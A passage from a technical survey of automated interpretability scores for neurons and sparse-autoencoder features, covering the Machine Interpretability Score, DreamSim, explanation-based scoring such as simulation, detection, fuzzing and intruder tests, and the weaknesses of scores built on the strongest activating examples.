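8. Estimate the noise ceiling by splitting the participants into two random halves. If the average ratings of the halves have a correlation of r, the ceiling for the full group is √(2r/(1 + r)). For r = 0.6, this is 0.87.
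9. Calculate the correlation within each network as well as across all of them. If one network has higher scores and higher ratings than another, pooling their units can produce a correlation even if the score can't distinguish the units within either network.
10. Compare the score with simpler alternatives, such as colour similarity, and with at least one other embedding model.
11. Look at the units on which people and the score disagree most. If the units that score too high all have grass in the background, for instance, the crops need attention.
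12. Repeat the test after training a network to improve the score. Dreyer and colleagues report no such test for the networks in their training experiments.

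## Letting a program take the human matching test

Dreyer and colleagues designed the clarity score first, then checked whether people agreed with it. In their 2024 follow-up, Zimmermann and colleagues instead started from the two-choice matching test given to people and wrote a program that takes it. The Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) is the program's estimated probability of choosing correctly.

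### From similarities to a probability

The program gets the same kind of task as people did, with nine strongly activating references, nine weakly activating ones and one query image from each end of the range. It then does the following:

1. Measure the similarity of each query image to every reference image, and average the nine similarities in each group.
2. For each query image, subtract its average similarity to the weak references from its average similarity to the strong ones. Call the result Δ₊ for the strongly activating query and Δ₋ for the weakly activating one.
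3. Subtract Δ₋ from Δ₊ to get the margin.
4. Convert the margin into a probability, p = σ((Δ₊ − Δ₋) / 0.16), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the sigmoid function.

The MIS is the average of p over 20 tasks.

Suppose a unit responds to dog heads. The strong query, a new picture of a dog, has an average similarity of 0.50 to the strong references and 0.20 to the weak ones, so Δ₊ is 0.30. The weak query, a picture of a lake, has averages of 0.20 and 0.25, so Δ₋ is −0.05. The margin is 0.35. Dividing by 0.16 gives 2.19, and the sigmoid turns this into a probability of 0.90.

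The program would still choose correctly if the lake picture resembled the dogs more than it resembled the weak references, as long as that difference was larger for the dog picture. If Δ₋ were 0.10, for instance, the margin would be 0.20 and the probability 0.78.

The MIS can be lower than the share of tasks that the program gets right. If the margin were 0.10 in all 20 tasks, the program would choose correctly every time, but the MIS would be only 0.65. This makes sense for a score meant to predict human answers, because people make mistakes when one image is only slightly more similar than the other.

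The score is quick to compute. The program runs the dataset through the network once to rank the images, and it can embed each image once and reuse the stored vector for every unit. Zimmermann and colleagues scored all the units of a network in less than an hour on average, using a single graphics card. They left out units whose activation varied by less than 10⁻⁸ over the ImageNet training set.

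They used 20 tasks because earlier human studies had used up to 20. In GoogLeNet, the score stabilized as the number of tasks approached 20. It stabilized more slowly when they rebuilt every task each time they added one. This rebuilding happens in practice because a new task changes which images serve as references in the others.

### Whether 0.16 multiplies or divides

The formula above differs from the published one, which multiplies the margin by 0.16. The workshop version, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024), also uses multiplication.

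Multiplying the margin by 0.16 can't produce the reported scores. The similarities are cosines between −1 and 1, so the margin can't exceed 4. The largest product is therefore 0.64, and its sigmoid is 0.65. That would be the highest possible MIS, but the researchers report averages of 0.99 for some groups of units. In the dog example, multiplication would give a probability of 0.51, barely better than guessing.

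If the formula divides by the constant, an average of 0.99 requires a typical margin of about 0.74, which is plausible for a unit whose strong images are alike and differ clearly from its weak ones. So the constant is probably a divisor that the paper misprints as a multiplier. Anyone implementing the score from the formula should first check that their code reproduces a few published values.

The researchers chose the constant so that the scores would cover roughly the same range as people's results. They fitted it on a random 5% of the units (about 38) in IMI, the 2023 dataset of human answers. Overfitting is unlikely with a single constant. The sigmoid always rises with the margin, so changing the constant can't reverse the order of two units on a single task. It can change their overall ranking only because scores are averaged over tasks.

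### DreamSim

The other main part of the MIS is its similarity function, DreamSim, which Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) trained to judge similarity as people do. They used an image generator to make about 20,000 sets of three images, each with a reference and two variations, and asked people which variation looked more like the reference. The variations differ in features such as pose, colour, layout and the number of objects.

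DreamSim joins the vectors of several pretrained models into one long vector and adjusts them to match these human choices. According to *Not Every Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (2024), a study of originality in image generators, the models are DINO (the predecessor of DINOv2), CLIP, and an open version of CLIP. The similarity of two images is the cosine of the angle between their adjusted vectors.

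Fu and colleagues report that DreamSim predicts people's choices with 96% accuracy on their own dataset. High accuracy is easier to reach on this dataset because they kept only sets on which different people agree. They also found that DreamSim relies heavily on the main object and its meaning but still responds to colour and layout, which general-purpose embedding models tend to neglect. That should help with units that detect a colour or a simple arrangement of shapes.

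Zimmermann and colleagues tried two older similarity functions, LPIPS and DISTS, which compare the responses of networks trained only on ImageNet. The correlation between the MIS and the human scores of individual units was 0.50 with LPIPS, 0.70 with DISTS and 0.80 with DreamSim. The score's accuracy therefore depends heavily on which similarity function is used.

Another comparison suggests that DreamSim also handles textures well, which many units in early layers detect. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) tested whether the three functions rate two crops of the same original texture as more alike than a crop and a synthetic imitation. DreamSim did so most consistently over 10,000 pairs for each method of imitation. However, the test assumes that people would also see the two original crops as more alike, and the paper did not collect human judgments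 to check this.

### Agreement with the earlier human answers

For whole networks, the correlation between the average MIS and the average human score in IMI was 0.98, and the rank correlation was 0.94. The comparison has 14 points because the human study tested two of its nine models in several settings. Most of the variation among these points probably comes from the harder versions of the test, which used less extreme query images, so the high correlation may mainly show that the MIS falls when the test gets harder.

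LPIPS and DISTS also did well at this level, even though they were much worse at predicting individual units. Averaging over dozens of units cancels most of the errors in a score, so agreement between averages doesn't show whether the score is good or mediocre for individual units.

For individual units, the correlation of 0.80 is close to the noise ceiling, which Zimmermann and colleagues estimate at 0.82. If that estimate is right, the MIS predicts nearly all the variation in these human scores that isn't noise. A better similarity function could score only slightly higher on the same data, and the researchers note that detecting further improvement might require more human answers.

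However, their description of how they computed the ceiling doesn't fit the result. They say that they simulated 30 answers for each unit, using its measured human score as the true rate of correct answers, and then correlated the simulated scores with the MIS. But this adds noise to scores that are already noisy, so the correlation should be below 0.80. The 0.82 must come from a somewhat different calculation. It is still plausible, since the earlier worked example gave a ceiling of 0.81.

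An earlier preprint, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel's *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, also sorted the units into 20 groups by their MIS and found a correlation of 0.99 between the groups' MIS and their average human scores. Averaging removes the noise in the human scores, but it also removes any real differences between units with the same MIS, so this correlation is little help in judging how far to trust a single unit's MIS.

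The method also worked for synthetic images. With feature visualisations as references and the same settings, the correlation across models was 0.95. A unit's MIS depends on the kind of image used to show it. The score can be high with photographs and low with synthetic images, just as people may understand the unit from one kind of image and not the other.

### Predicting the results for untested units

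The most convincing evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers computed the MIS before collecting any human answers. They used GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50. IMI contains human scores for 96 random units in each network. From the remaining units of each network, the researchers picked the 42 with the highest MIS and the 42 with the lowest. The high group averaged an MIS of 0.99 in both networks, while the low group averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in the ResNet-50.

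They then gave the matching test for these 168 units to 236 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. At $2.79 per session, this would have cost about $660 if each worker took part once. People did best on the units with the highest MIS and worst on those with the lowest, with the random units from IMI in between. All these differences were statistically significant. The human scores were close to the predicted ones, and the correlation between the MIS and the new human scores was 0.85.

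A correct forecast is stronger evidence than an equally good fit to old data. Researchers who already have the human answers can try several similarity functions, ways of averaging and numbers of tasks, and keep whatever agrees best with those answers. Even if they formally fit only one constant, they may have tuned their other choices to the data too. In this study, the researchers had to make every choice before the human answers existed, so the forecast could have failed.

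Choosing units with extreme scores made the MIS more likely to fail, because the 42 highest-scoring units out of thousands will include many that the program overrates. If the MIS were mostly error, people would have found these units no easier than random ones.

The correlation of 0.85 comes from a sample of extremes, which tends to produce a higher correlation than a random sample. Suppose people average 95% on the easy units and 62% on the hard ones, with standard deviations of 5 and 12 percentage points within the groups. The correlation would then be about 0.87 even if the MIS were unrelated to the order of the units within either group. The experiment shows that the MIS can find a network's easiest and hardest units, but only the older, random sample provides evidence that it can rank the units in between.

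### How the MIS differs from clarity

Both scores are built from average similarities, and a little algebra shows how they are related. Let C₊ be the average similarity between two strongly activating images, C₋ the average similarity between two weakly activating images, and X the average similarity between a strong image and a weak one. Over many tasks, the average margin is approximately

margin = C₊ + C₋ − 2X.

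In the dog example, C₊ is 0.50, C₋ is 0.25 and X is 0.20, which gives 0.35 as before.

C₊ is essentially clarity, computed with DreamSim on whole images instead of DINOv2 on crops. The other two terms come from the weak examples, which clarity ignores. They can make the two scores disagree completely, as these imaginary units show:

| Unit | Clarity (C₊) | C₋ | X | Margin | Approximate MIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
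| Random images at both ends | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Left-facing dogs activate it, right-facing dogs suppress it | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Cats and cars activate it, the weak images are unrelated | 0.48 | 0 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| Nothing in common at the strong end, corn at the weak end | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.99 |

Clarity has to be compared with its value for random images, which is 0.20 here. The MIS doesn't need this comparison because the baseline cancels out in the margin, so the unit with random images scores 0.50, the probability of guessing correctly. An MIS of 0.90 predicts that people will choose correctly about 90% of the time.

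The dog unit has high clarity but a low MIS. Its strong images look alike, but so do its weak ones, and a program that compares whole images finds little difference between the two groups. A person who noticed which way the dogs were facing would pass nearly every task. The MIS would be too low in this case because people can concentrate on one property and ignore the rest, while the program weighs everything in the image.

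The corn unit is the opposite case. Zimmermann and colleagues score units in layers whose outputs can be negative, such as convolutional layers, so the images that activate a unit least may show whatever suppresses it most. If those images all show corn, both the program and people can pass the test by elimination, so the unit's MIS of 0.99 may accurately predict people's results. But people would have learned nothing about what activates the unit, and its clarity of 0 reflects that better.

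Colin and colleagues check for elimination by replacing the strongest images with middling ones, and running this check with a program would take very little effort. For the corn unit, the MIS would stay at 0.99 after the replacement, which would show that the strong images had contributed nothing to the score.

The cat-and-car unit shows that a unit can have a high MIS without having a single theme. A new picture of a cat only has to resemble the cats among the references to score higher than a weak query that resembles none of them. People would pass the test for the same reason. A researcher looking for units with one meaning would need a separate score, such as polysemanticity.

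Holding out the query images stops people from recognising a picture they have just seen and stops the program from comparing an image with itself. Clarity already avoids that comparison by leaving out each example's similarity to itself, so holding out the images matters less.

The MIS is better for predicting success on the matching test, on which it was validated. Clarity is better for describing how coherent the strong examples look. It also works when the weak examples are uninformative, for instance when a ReLU gives thousands of images the same activation of zero.

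### Scores near the top and later versions

The sigmoid compresses high scores. Margins of 0.8 and 1.2 give probabilities of 0.993 and 0.999, so units with quite different margins get almost the same score. Zhou and Klindt (2026) ran into this problem in *Complete or Sparse* when they applied the MIS to language models, where accuracy was at its ceiling. They instead used the logit, the number that goes into the sigmoid, because it keeps rising with the margin.

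They also used the MIS to test a theory about why networks develop units that represent one thing. The theory predicts that such units have counterparts in other networks trained on similar data. For each unit, they found the highest correlation between its activations and those of any unit in a second network. This correlation was higher for units with a higher MIS in all twelve comparisons among four image networks.

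They repeated the analysis with recordings of 58 and 110 neurons from the visual cortex of two macaques that had looked at 3,200 photographs. The relationships were again positive, but weak (0.16 in one direction and 0.14 in the other) and not statistically significant. With so few photographs, the strongest examples are also less extreme. The top 200 would be more than 6% of the set, compared with less than 0.02% of ImageNet.

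Issa, Liu and Klindt (2026), in *AutoPsych*, replace people with a similarity model in a different task, finding the odd one out, which measures how consistent a unit's strongest examples are. A second version compares several units to estimate how many distinct concepts they cover, which is closer to what redundancy is meant to capture. Issa and colleagues propose both tasks for comparing types of sparse autoencoder and say the approach can be adapted to text and biological data.

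## Scoring neurons and features in language models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a unit has a separate activation at every token. The unit's example set is therefore a collection of short excerpts. With photographs, a program can use a heatmap to crop the image to the part that activated the unit. Cropping text is harder, since a unit may activate on the word "it" because of a name two sentences earlier, which a tight crop would remove. Researchers usually keep a fixed window of context and mark the tokens on which the unit activates.

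A marked token is more ambiguous than an image crop. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, give the example of "Socrates" in an argument that ends "therefore Socrates is mortal". A unit that activates there may respond to that name, to names in general, to the subject of a premise, to a step in a logical argument or just to the capital letter. A crop of a dog's ear also allows several interpretations, such as the ear's shape or texture, but these are closely related.

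Perhaps for this reason, most scores for language models rely on written descriptions. A language model describes what a unit's excerpts have in common, and the score measures how useful that description is. A smaller group of methods uses only the examples, as clarity and the MIS do.

### Predicting activations from an explanation

Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the first approach in 2023. They had GPT-4 explain a neuron from five excerpts that strongly activated it, with the activations rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10. Then, in a step called simulation, GPT-4 used only the explanation to predict the activation, from 0 to 10, for every token in some new text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. According to Zhang and Wang, OpenAI scored all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL this way, and only about 1,000 reached 0.8.

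Simulation is expensive because the model has to make a prediction for each token. In 2024, Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues at EleutherAI replaced it with yes-or-no questions. In detection, a judge (another language model) reads the explanation and an excerpt, and decides whether the unit activates anywhere in the excerpt. In fuzzing, some tokens in the excerpt are marked, and the judge decides whether they fit the explanation. Zhang and Wang put the cost for 1.5 million features at about $1,300, compared with $200,000 for earlier methods. Part of the saving comes from using open models instead of paid ones.

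As an example of detection, suppose a feature activates on units of measurement, but the explanation is "units of weight":

| Excerpt | Does the feature activate? | Judge's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 40 kg of flour | Yes | Yes |
| three tonnes of gravel | Yes | Yes |
| a delay of six hours | Yes | No |
| 12 miles from the coast | Yes | No |
| the weight of expectation | No | Yes |
| a red bicycle | No | No |
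| the court adjourned | No | No |
| she closed the window | No | No |

The judge recognises two of the four activating excerpts and rejects three of the four others. The usual score is balanced accuracy, the average of these two rates, or (0.5 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.625. A judge that labels every excerpt as activating scores 0.5. With the explanation "units of measurement", the judge would probably classify all eight correctly and score 1, although the feature is the same. A low score can therefore mean that the explanation is poor, that the judge is weak or that the feature has no short description.

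The score also depends on which excerpts the judge sees. Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that activates on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of text may well contain neither. A judge given the explanation "Socrates" would then correctly answer no every time, even though the explanation leaves out Los Angeles. Researchers avoid this by deliberately including activating excerpts, but they then have to make sure that these differ from the other excerpts only in meaning.

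### Finding the text that does not belong

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, consider a feature interpretable if a person can tell what activates it from what doesn't, even if they can't put the difference into words. In their main test, intruder detection, a judge sees five excerpts of 32 tokens, four that activate the feature and one, the intruder, that doesn't, and tries to pick out the intruder. The program marks the activating tokens in the four excerpts and about as many random tokens in the intruder. The score is the share of correct answers, and guessing gives 20%.

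The four activating excerpts all come from the same tenth of the feature's activation range, so the test also covers weak activations. Paulo and Belrose used it on 105 features from sparse autoencoders they trained on SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters. They took the human version of the test themselves, answering 10 to 20 questions for most features. Their accuracy was 64% overall and 78% for the strongest activations. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%.

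A polysemantic feature can still score highly. Suppose a feature responds equally often to two unrelated themes, and a perfect judge sees four of its excerpts and an intruder. All four excerpts share a theme with probability 1/8, which makes the intruder obvious. Each theme has two excerpts with probability 3/8, and the intruder is then the only excerpt without a match. In the remaining half of cases, three excerpts share a theme and the fourth looks as out of place as the intruder, so the judge must guess between them. The expected accuracy is 1/8 + 3/8 + 1/4 = 75%, well above the average in the study.

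The second method, example embedding scoring, is very close to the MIS, with embedded excerpts in place of images. The main difference is that it computes an AUC instead of a probability, and 0.5 again means guessing.

The table shows how well each automated score correlated with the human intruder scores, over slightly more than 100 features:

| Automated score | Correlation with people | Uses the marks? |
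|---|---|---|
| Example embedding, after fine-tuning | 0.78 | Yes |
| Fuzzing | 0.77 | Yes |
| Intruder detection by a language model | 0.75 | Yes |
| Detection | 0.48 | No |
| Example embedding, before fine-tuning | 0.42 | Not reliably |

The paper's conclusion ranks example embedding below intruder detection by a language model, but in these results example embedding is slightly ahead. The order depends on which language model is the judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human scores, while a Llama model with 8 billion parameters reached only 0.52. With about 100 features, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.78 runs from roughly 0.69 to 0.85, so the study can't reliably rank the top three methods.

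It does separate them from the bottom two, possibly because of the marks. In detection, the judge sees no marks, and Paulo and Belrose suspect that an ordinary embedding model can't interpret them. They fine-tuned their embedding model, which has 400 million parameters, on about 300 features from another language model, all of which had scored above 0.7 on both fuzzing and detection. The embedding score needs no explanations in use, but its model was fine-tuned on features that have good ones, which may partly explain why its highest correlation with any other score was with fuzzing, at 0.87.

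The human data are limited. The raters had designed the test, and they saw the same features repeatedly, so they could learn from earlier questions. Two raters' scores on 40 features had a correlation of 0.87. With only three to five questions per feature, chance should have made the correlation much lower if the raters had answered different questions. They probably answered the same ones. If so, the correlation shows that they interpreted the same excerpts similarly, but it is weaker evidence of how reliably a few questions measure a feature.

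A person or a program could also learn to identify the intruder by the pattern of its marks, without understanding the theme. Many features activate on several adjacent tokens, while random marks in the intruder are usually scattered.

### Answers that the marks give away

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found a flaw of this kind in fuzzing. Its main data come from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores explanations and scores for sparse autoencoder features. They consist of the 1,001 fuzzing runs stored there for 500 random features of GPT-2 small. A typical run has 20 excerpts that activate the feature and 5 that don't.

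The scoring software cuts each activating excerpt to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so the strongest token is the ninth in 91.3% of them. That token is nearly always marked. In non-activating excerpts, the software places marks using a fixed random seed, which almost never marks the ninth token. A rule that answers yes whenever the ninth token is marked therefore has a balanced accuracy of 0.979, without using the explanation or the text. The language models that judged the same excerpts scored 0.838.

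Counting the marks works almost as well. The activating excerpts average 1.9 marks and the others average 3.6, and a rule based on this difference reaches 0.969.

Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software and had to infer which version the site had used. If the marks in the non-activating excerpts were in fact placed at random, about a fifth of those excerpts would have one on the ninth token (3.6 / 17). The first rule would then score 0.880 and no longer reliably beat the language models. The counting rule is more reliable evidence because it does not depend on where the marks are.

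Other software has different flaws. Neuronpedia's excerpts for 12 features of the larger model Gemma 2 are longer, and the peak can be anywhere in them. The position rule is nearly useless on these excerpts, scoring 0.552, but the counting rule scores 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the language models. The current version of EleutherAI's scoring software always marks the same position in a non-activating excerpt, and a rule that uses this scores 0.978. The software also reuses a random seed, so the model writing the explanation has already seen 10 of each feature's 50 test excerpts.

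Simulation scores have a related weakness. OpenAI's test sets mix excerpts that strongly activate a neuron with random ones, so a simulation can earn a positive score by telling the excerpts apart, without identifying which tokens activate the neuron. Suppose the activations are 0, 0 and 6 in one excerpt and 0, 0 and 0 in another. Predicting 1 for every token of the first excerpt and 0 for every token of the second gives a correlation of 0.45. OpenAI's published files list each neuron's five strongest excerpts first. On 400 neurons, a rule that predicts activity throughout those five had an average correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 did not see this order, so it could not have used the rule, but the comparison shows that a score of 0.160 requires little skill at telling tokens within an excerpt apart.

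Chen separates the two skills by splitting the correlation r into two parts:

r = r_w · √(1 − η²) · √(1 − η̂²) + r_b · η · η̂.

Here r_w is the correlation within excerpts, after subtracting each excerpt's average, and r_b is the correlation between the excerpts' averages. The quantities η and η̂ measure how much of the variation in the actual and predicted activations lies between excerpts. In the small example, the predictions don't vary within an excerpt, so η̂ is 1, the first part is zero, and all of the 0.45 comes from the second. Reporting r_w separately would show whether a simulator can find the right tokens.

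To check whether the judges used this shortcut, Chen looked at the few excerpts in a smaller set of 50 features where the ninth-token rule gives the wrong answer, 16 for each of three language models. The models rarely followed the rule, accepting 9 or 10 of the 11 activating excerpts without a central mark and rejecting all 5 non-activating excerpts with one. However, their accuracy on a feature was somewhat higher when the counting rule also did well, so they may have used the number of marks.

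It is also unclear whether the shortcuts change which features look best. Chen tested this with simulation on 49 features, using a commercial model called Jev that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers. The average score was 0.478 on Neuronpedia's centred excerpts and 0.331 on new excerpts cut at random positions. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.73, and the test did not show that centring reordered the features. But the test used only one judge and one sparse autoencoder, and the new excerpts were longer. When Chen ran the same test on artificial scores, it detected a problem only if centring determined at least 60% of the score, so it could easily have missed a partial reordering.

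Cutting excerpts at random positions removes the position cue. On the new excerpts, the best rule that used the same position for every feature scored only 0.015. Jev scored 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with explanations of other features, so it was clearly using the explanations. For fuzzing, Chen proposes giving the non-activating excerpts the same pattern of marks as the activating ones, but did not build this test. Anyone who publishes a score can add two baselines with little extra work: the best rule that ignores the explanation, and the same judge with shuffled explanations. Intruder detection needs a similar check, such as a rule that picks the excerpt whose marks are most scattered.

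### Several meanings per unit

An explanation is usually a single sentence, which suits a unit with one meaning. To find out whether a unit has several meanings, a program has to group the excerpts that activate it. An ordinary text embedding may group them by topic rather than by what the unit responded to. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (Foote, 2024) uses the network's internal values instead.

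A neuron embedding is the list of products of a neuron's inputs h and its weights w, before the neuron adds them up:

e = h ⊙ w,

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Suppose the weights are (2, 2, 0), and two tokens have the input vectors (3, 0, 5) and (0, 3, 5). The input vectors are fairly similar, with a cosine of 0.74, because they share the large third entry. But the neuron ignores that entry. The neuron embeddings are (6, 0, 0) and (0, 6, 0), with a similarity of 0. Both add up to 6, so the neuron activates equally for two different reasons. This does for text roughly what cropping does for images, since it removes the information that the neuron doesn't use.

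Foote collected up to 100 excerpts for each neuron in GPT-2 small, each of which activated the neuron to at least 75% of its highest known activation. The program merges similar excerpts step by step and stops when the remaining groups are more than 0.5 apart in cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity). Unlike the k-means step in the SemanticLens polysemanticity score, this method doesn't require the number of groups to be set in advance. Compared with the plain input vectors, neuron embeddings reduced the typical distance within groups from 0.31 to 0.21 and increased the distance between groups from 0.63 to 0.73.

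One neuron had a main behaviour and a rare one, with almost 50 excerpts showing the main behaviour for each one showing the rare behaviour. A reader given 30 random excerpts would have a better than even chance of seeing only the main behaviour.

Foote proposes three measures of polysemanticity: the number of groups, the distance between them, and the average distance between all excerpts. The last is one minus clarity, computed with neuron embeddings. No human study supports these measures. Tighter groups show that the neuron's weights matter to the result, but a person might still find two excerpts in one group unrelated, or see the same theme in two groups.

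*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* still uses explanations but gives each unit five of them. The program takes 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of the unit's activations, embeds them and groups them into five clusters with k-means. A language model then describes each cluster. The polysemanticity score is the average cosine similarity between the five descriptions, so a low score means the unit responds to unrelated things. For one neuron that OpenAI had labelled as possibly having a single meaning, the descriptions included quantities and time periods, personal experiences, and the words "a" and "an" before certain nouns.

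To test a description, the researchers generate texts that fit it and compare the unit's activations on them with its activations on ordinary text. The result is an AUC. The comparison with OpenAI's single explanations, on GPT-2 XL neurons, looks very different depending on how the five descriptions count:

| Descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons | AUC |
|---|---|
| PRISM, best of five | 0.85 |
| PRISM, average of five | 0.65 |
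| OpenAI's single explanation | 0.64 |
| Five descriptions of other neurons, best of five | 0.65 |
| Five descriptions of other neurons, average of five | 0.52 |

PRISM gets five chances to score well because only the best of its five descriptions counts. When five descriptions of other neurons are scored the same way, they do about as well as OpenAI's one real explanation. PRISM's best description does clearly better than that, so it does capture something. But a neuron only counts as polysemantic if at least two different descriptions are right, so the average score is more relevant to polysemanticity. With an average of 0.65, many of the descriptions probably don't activate the neuron much.

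For the sparse autoencoder features of Gemma 2, the average was 0.43, which is worse than guessing. The best of five descriptions did slightly worse than a competing method's single description. The earlier human check covered only six features and used one rater, who was also a co-author, so it can't show whether the polysemanticity score agrees with people in general.

### Features that dominate the activations

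Most published scores for a sparse autoencoder are averages that weight every feature equally. Zhang and Wang argue that this hides problems, because a few features account for much of the activation. They define a feature's dominance as its share of the total activation on each token, averaged over many tokens. If the only active features on a token have activations of 6, 3 and 1, their shares are 60%, 30% and 10%. In autoencoders with thousands of features, the ten that activate most often typically provide 7.8% of the total activation.

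The argument rests on what the paper calls the Atomic Interpretable Unit framework. Researchers want to explain a model's behaviour as a sum of contributions from separate features, and this makes sense only if the features work as a set. Zhang and Wang derive five requirements:

- each feature represents one concept;
- no two features represent the same concept;
- together the features cover all the concepts;
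- no feature goes unused;
- only a few features are active on any input.

The first two correspond to low polysemanticity and low redundancy. The paper acknowledges that the framework is hard to apply in practice because no one has a list of the concepts in a real language model. Researchers can check the requirements directly only on artificial data, and need substitutes everywhere else.

For the first requirement, the substitute is a test called DAME. A language model writes an explanation of a feature in at most 15 words, and a judge uses it to rank three excerpts by how strongly they activate the feature. Only a perfect ranking counts, so random guessing succeeds one time in six. The researchers sampled 80 features from each autoencoder, 20 from each quarter of the dominance ranking, and scored more than 28,000 features from over 600 autoencoders.

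Features in the most dominant quarter averaged 61.8%, and the rest averaged 64.1%. The difference is statistically significant but small, and it appeared in only 65% of the autoencoders. It was largest, about five percentage points, in designs that fix the number of active features, such as TopK. In two other designs, dominant features did not score lower, possibly because the settings used left far more features active at once.

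The way the test selects excerpts may make it harder for dominant features, regardless of what they mean. According to the detailed procedure, the strong and middle excerpts come from just below the 20 strongest, with 20 in each group. The two groups will differ less for a feature that activates on thousands of excerpts than for one that activates on only 80. With thousands, their activations will be almost the same, and no explanation could separate them. Dominant features probably activate more often. But the deficit persisted when Zhang and Wang compared features that activate about equally often, so excerpt selection can't be the only cause. The deficit also appeared with longer explanations, and in 71 of 105 autoencoders trained on artificial data with known concepts, where no language model acted as judge.

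Users should also check that the excerpts are shuffled before the judge sees them. The procedure labels the strongest excerpt A, the middle one B and the weakest one C, so the correct order is the same for every question. If the judge always sees the excerpts in that order, it can get a perfect score by repeating it. This would raise the scores of all features alike, so it would not cause the deficit, but it would make 62% much less impressive.

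### Features with different examples and the same effect

A sparse autoencoder feature has an encoder vector, which determines when the feature activates, and a decoder vector, which the feature adds to the reconstruction when it does. Zhang and Wang count two features as redundant if their decoder vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this measure, a feature in the most dominant quarter typically has 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active feature.

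Some of these pairs activate on different text. In an autoencoder trained on the language model Pythia-160M, one feature activates on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". Their decoder vectors have a similarity of 0.74, but their encoder vectors have a similarity of 0.21. In the sample, the first feature activated 316 times, the second 57 times, and both together 7 times. Adding either feature's decoder vector to the model's activations changed the model's predictions in almost the same way. The paper calls this feature sharding.

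A redundancy score based on examples would miss such a pair, because the two sets of excerpts have little in common. This is the reverse of the zebra and the boarfish, whose stripes look alike but support different answers. A researcher would therefore need to measure both kinds of redundancy. Sharding is probably not the usual case, since 21.5% of pairs with similar decoder vectors activated in largely separate places.

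Decoder similarity is also only loosely related to similarity in meaning. Across 95,206 pairs of features, its rank correlation with the similarity of the features' written explanations was 0.42. The study included no human ratings, and most of its language models had fewer than 3 billion parameters.

### Counterparts of the three image scores

Clarity has the closest counterpart in language models, since a program can compute the average similarity of a unit's excerpts in the same way. This is difficult because the embedding model has to represent what the unit responded to, not the topic of the whole passage. Fine-tuning on marked text and neuron embeddings are two solutions, but only fine-tuning is supported by human data.

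The polysemanticity score has two counterparts for language models, PRISM and neuron embeddings, which each measure something slightly different. PRISM compares descriptions, so its score also depends on how a language model phrases them. Neuron embeddings compare excerpts using the network's own weights. This may be an advantage for neurons that respond to one word in all its senses, because an ordinary text embedding could make such a neuron appear to have several meanings.

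Decoder similarity is only a partial counterpart to redundancy, because it compares what features do instead of what activates them. A researcher could compute the original redundancy score for text by averaging the embeddings of each unit's excerpts, but would first have to deal with the embedding problem and with the fact that these averages are somewhat similar even when the excerpts are unrelated.

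Language-model research also lacks human data on the scale of IMI. The largest comparison here covers about 100 features from one small model, and its raters were the people who designed the test.

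## What scores built on the strongest examples miss

The clarity score of a unit in an ImageNet classifier is usually calculated from 30 of the 50,000 images the program searched. The unit may also activate on thousands of others, strongly enough to affect the network's answers, but these don't count toward the score.

### Clear at the top, mixed below

Suppose a unit's 30 strongest images all show cats, while the next 2,000 show cats, cushions, fur coats and carpets. Its clarity is high, but a person who concludes that it detects cats will often be wrong about when it activates. The human tests described earlier point to this problem, since people did much worse on the matching test when the query images were at the 99th percentile, and intruder detection in language models was easiest for the strongest activations.

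Scores for written descriptions have a similar weakness. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that asking raters whether a description fits a unit's strongest images measures only recall, the share of the activating images that the description covers, and not precision, the share of images fitting the description that activate the unit. Suppose 5,000 of 50,000 images show dogs, and a unit activates on only 50 images, all of dalmatians. The description "dog" has perfect recall but only 1% precision, and the correlation between whether an image shows a dog and whether the unit activates is less than 0.1.

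A description can also be too narrow. *Beyond Top Activations* found that recent methods in which a language model writes the description did no better than simpler ones. It attributes this partly to uneven quality and partly to the focus on the images that activate the neuron most strongly, which makes the descriptions too specific. If those images show tabbies asleep on sofas, for example, the language model may mention the sofas.

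One concept is rarely enough to describe a unit over its whole range of activations. In an automated comparison on the last block of a ResNet-50, Oikarinen and colleagues found that single class labels had an average correlation of 0.18 with the units' activations. Weighted sums of about four labels reached 0.29, which still leaves more than 90% of the variation unexplained.

The simplest remedy is to sample from the whole activation range. For its detection test, EleutherAI draws activating excerpts from different tenths of the range and adds random excerpts that don't activate the feature. To apply the same idea to clarity, a program can divide the activating images into ten bands, take 30 from each and score the clarity of each band separately. If clarity drops to the level of random images below the top one or two bands, the strongest examples are a poor guide to the unit.

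### A theme that changes with the dataset

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found that a neuron can have a clear theme in one dataset and a different one in another. BERT is a language model that turns a sentence into a vector of 768 numbers, and the researchers treated each number as a neuron. They ran about 625,000 sentences from four datasets through BERT.

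Among Quora questions, neuron 221 responded most strongly to those about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, its strongest responses were to sentences that began with a date and described an event. In a collection of novels, they were to sentences about someone taking an object out of a pocket or bag. Someone who saw only one of these datasets would have found a convincing explanation of the neuron.

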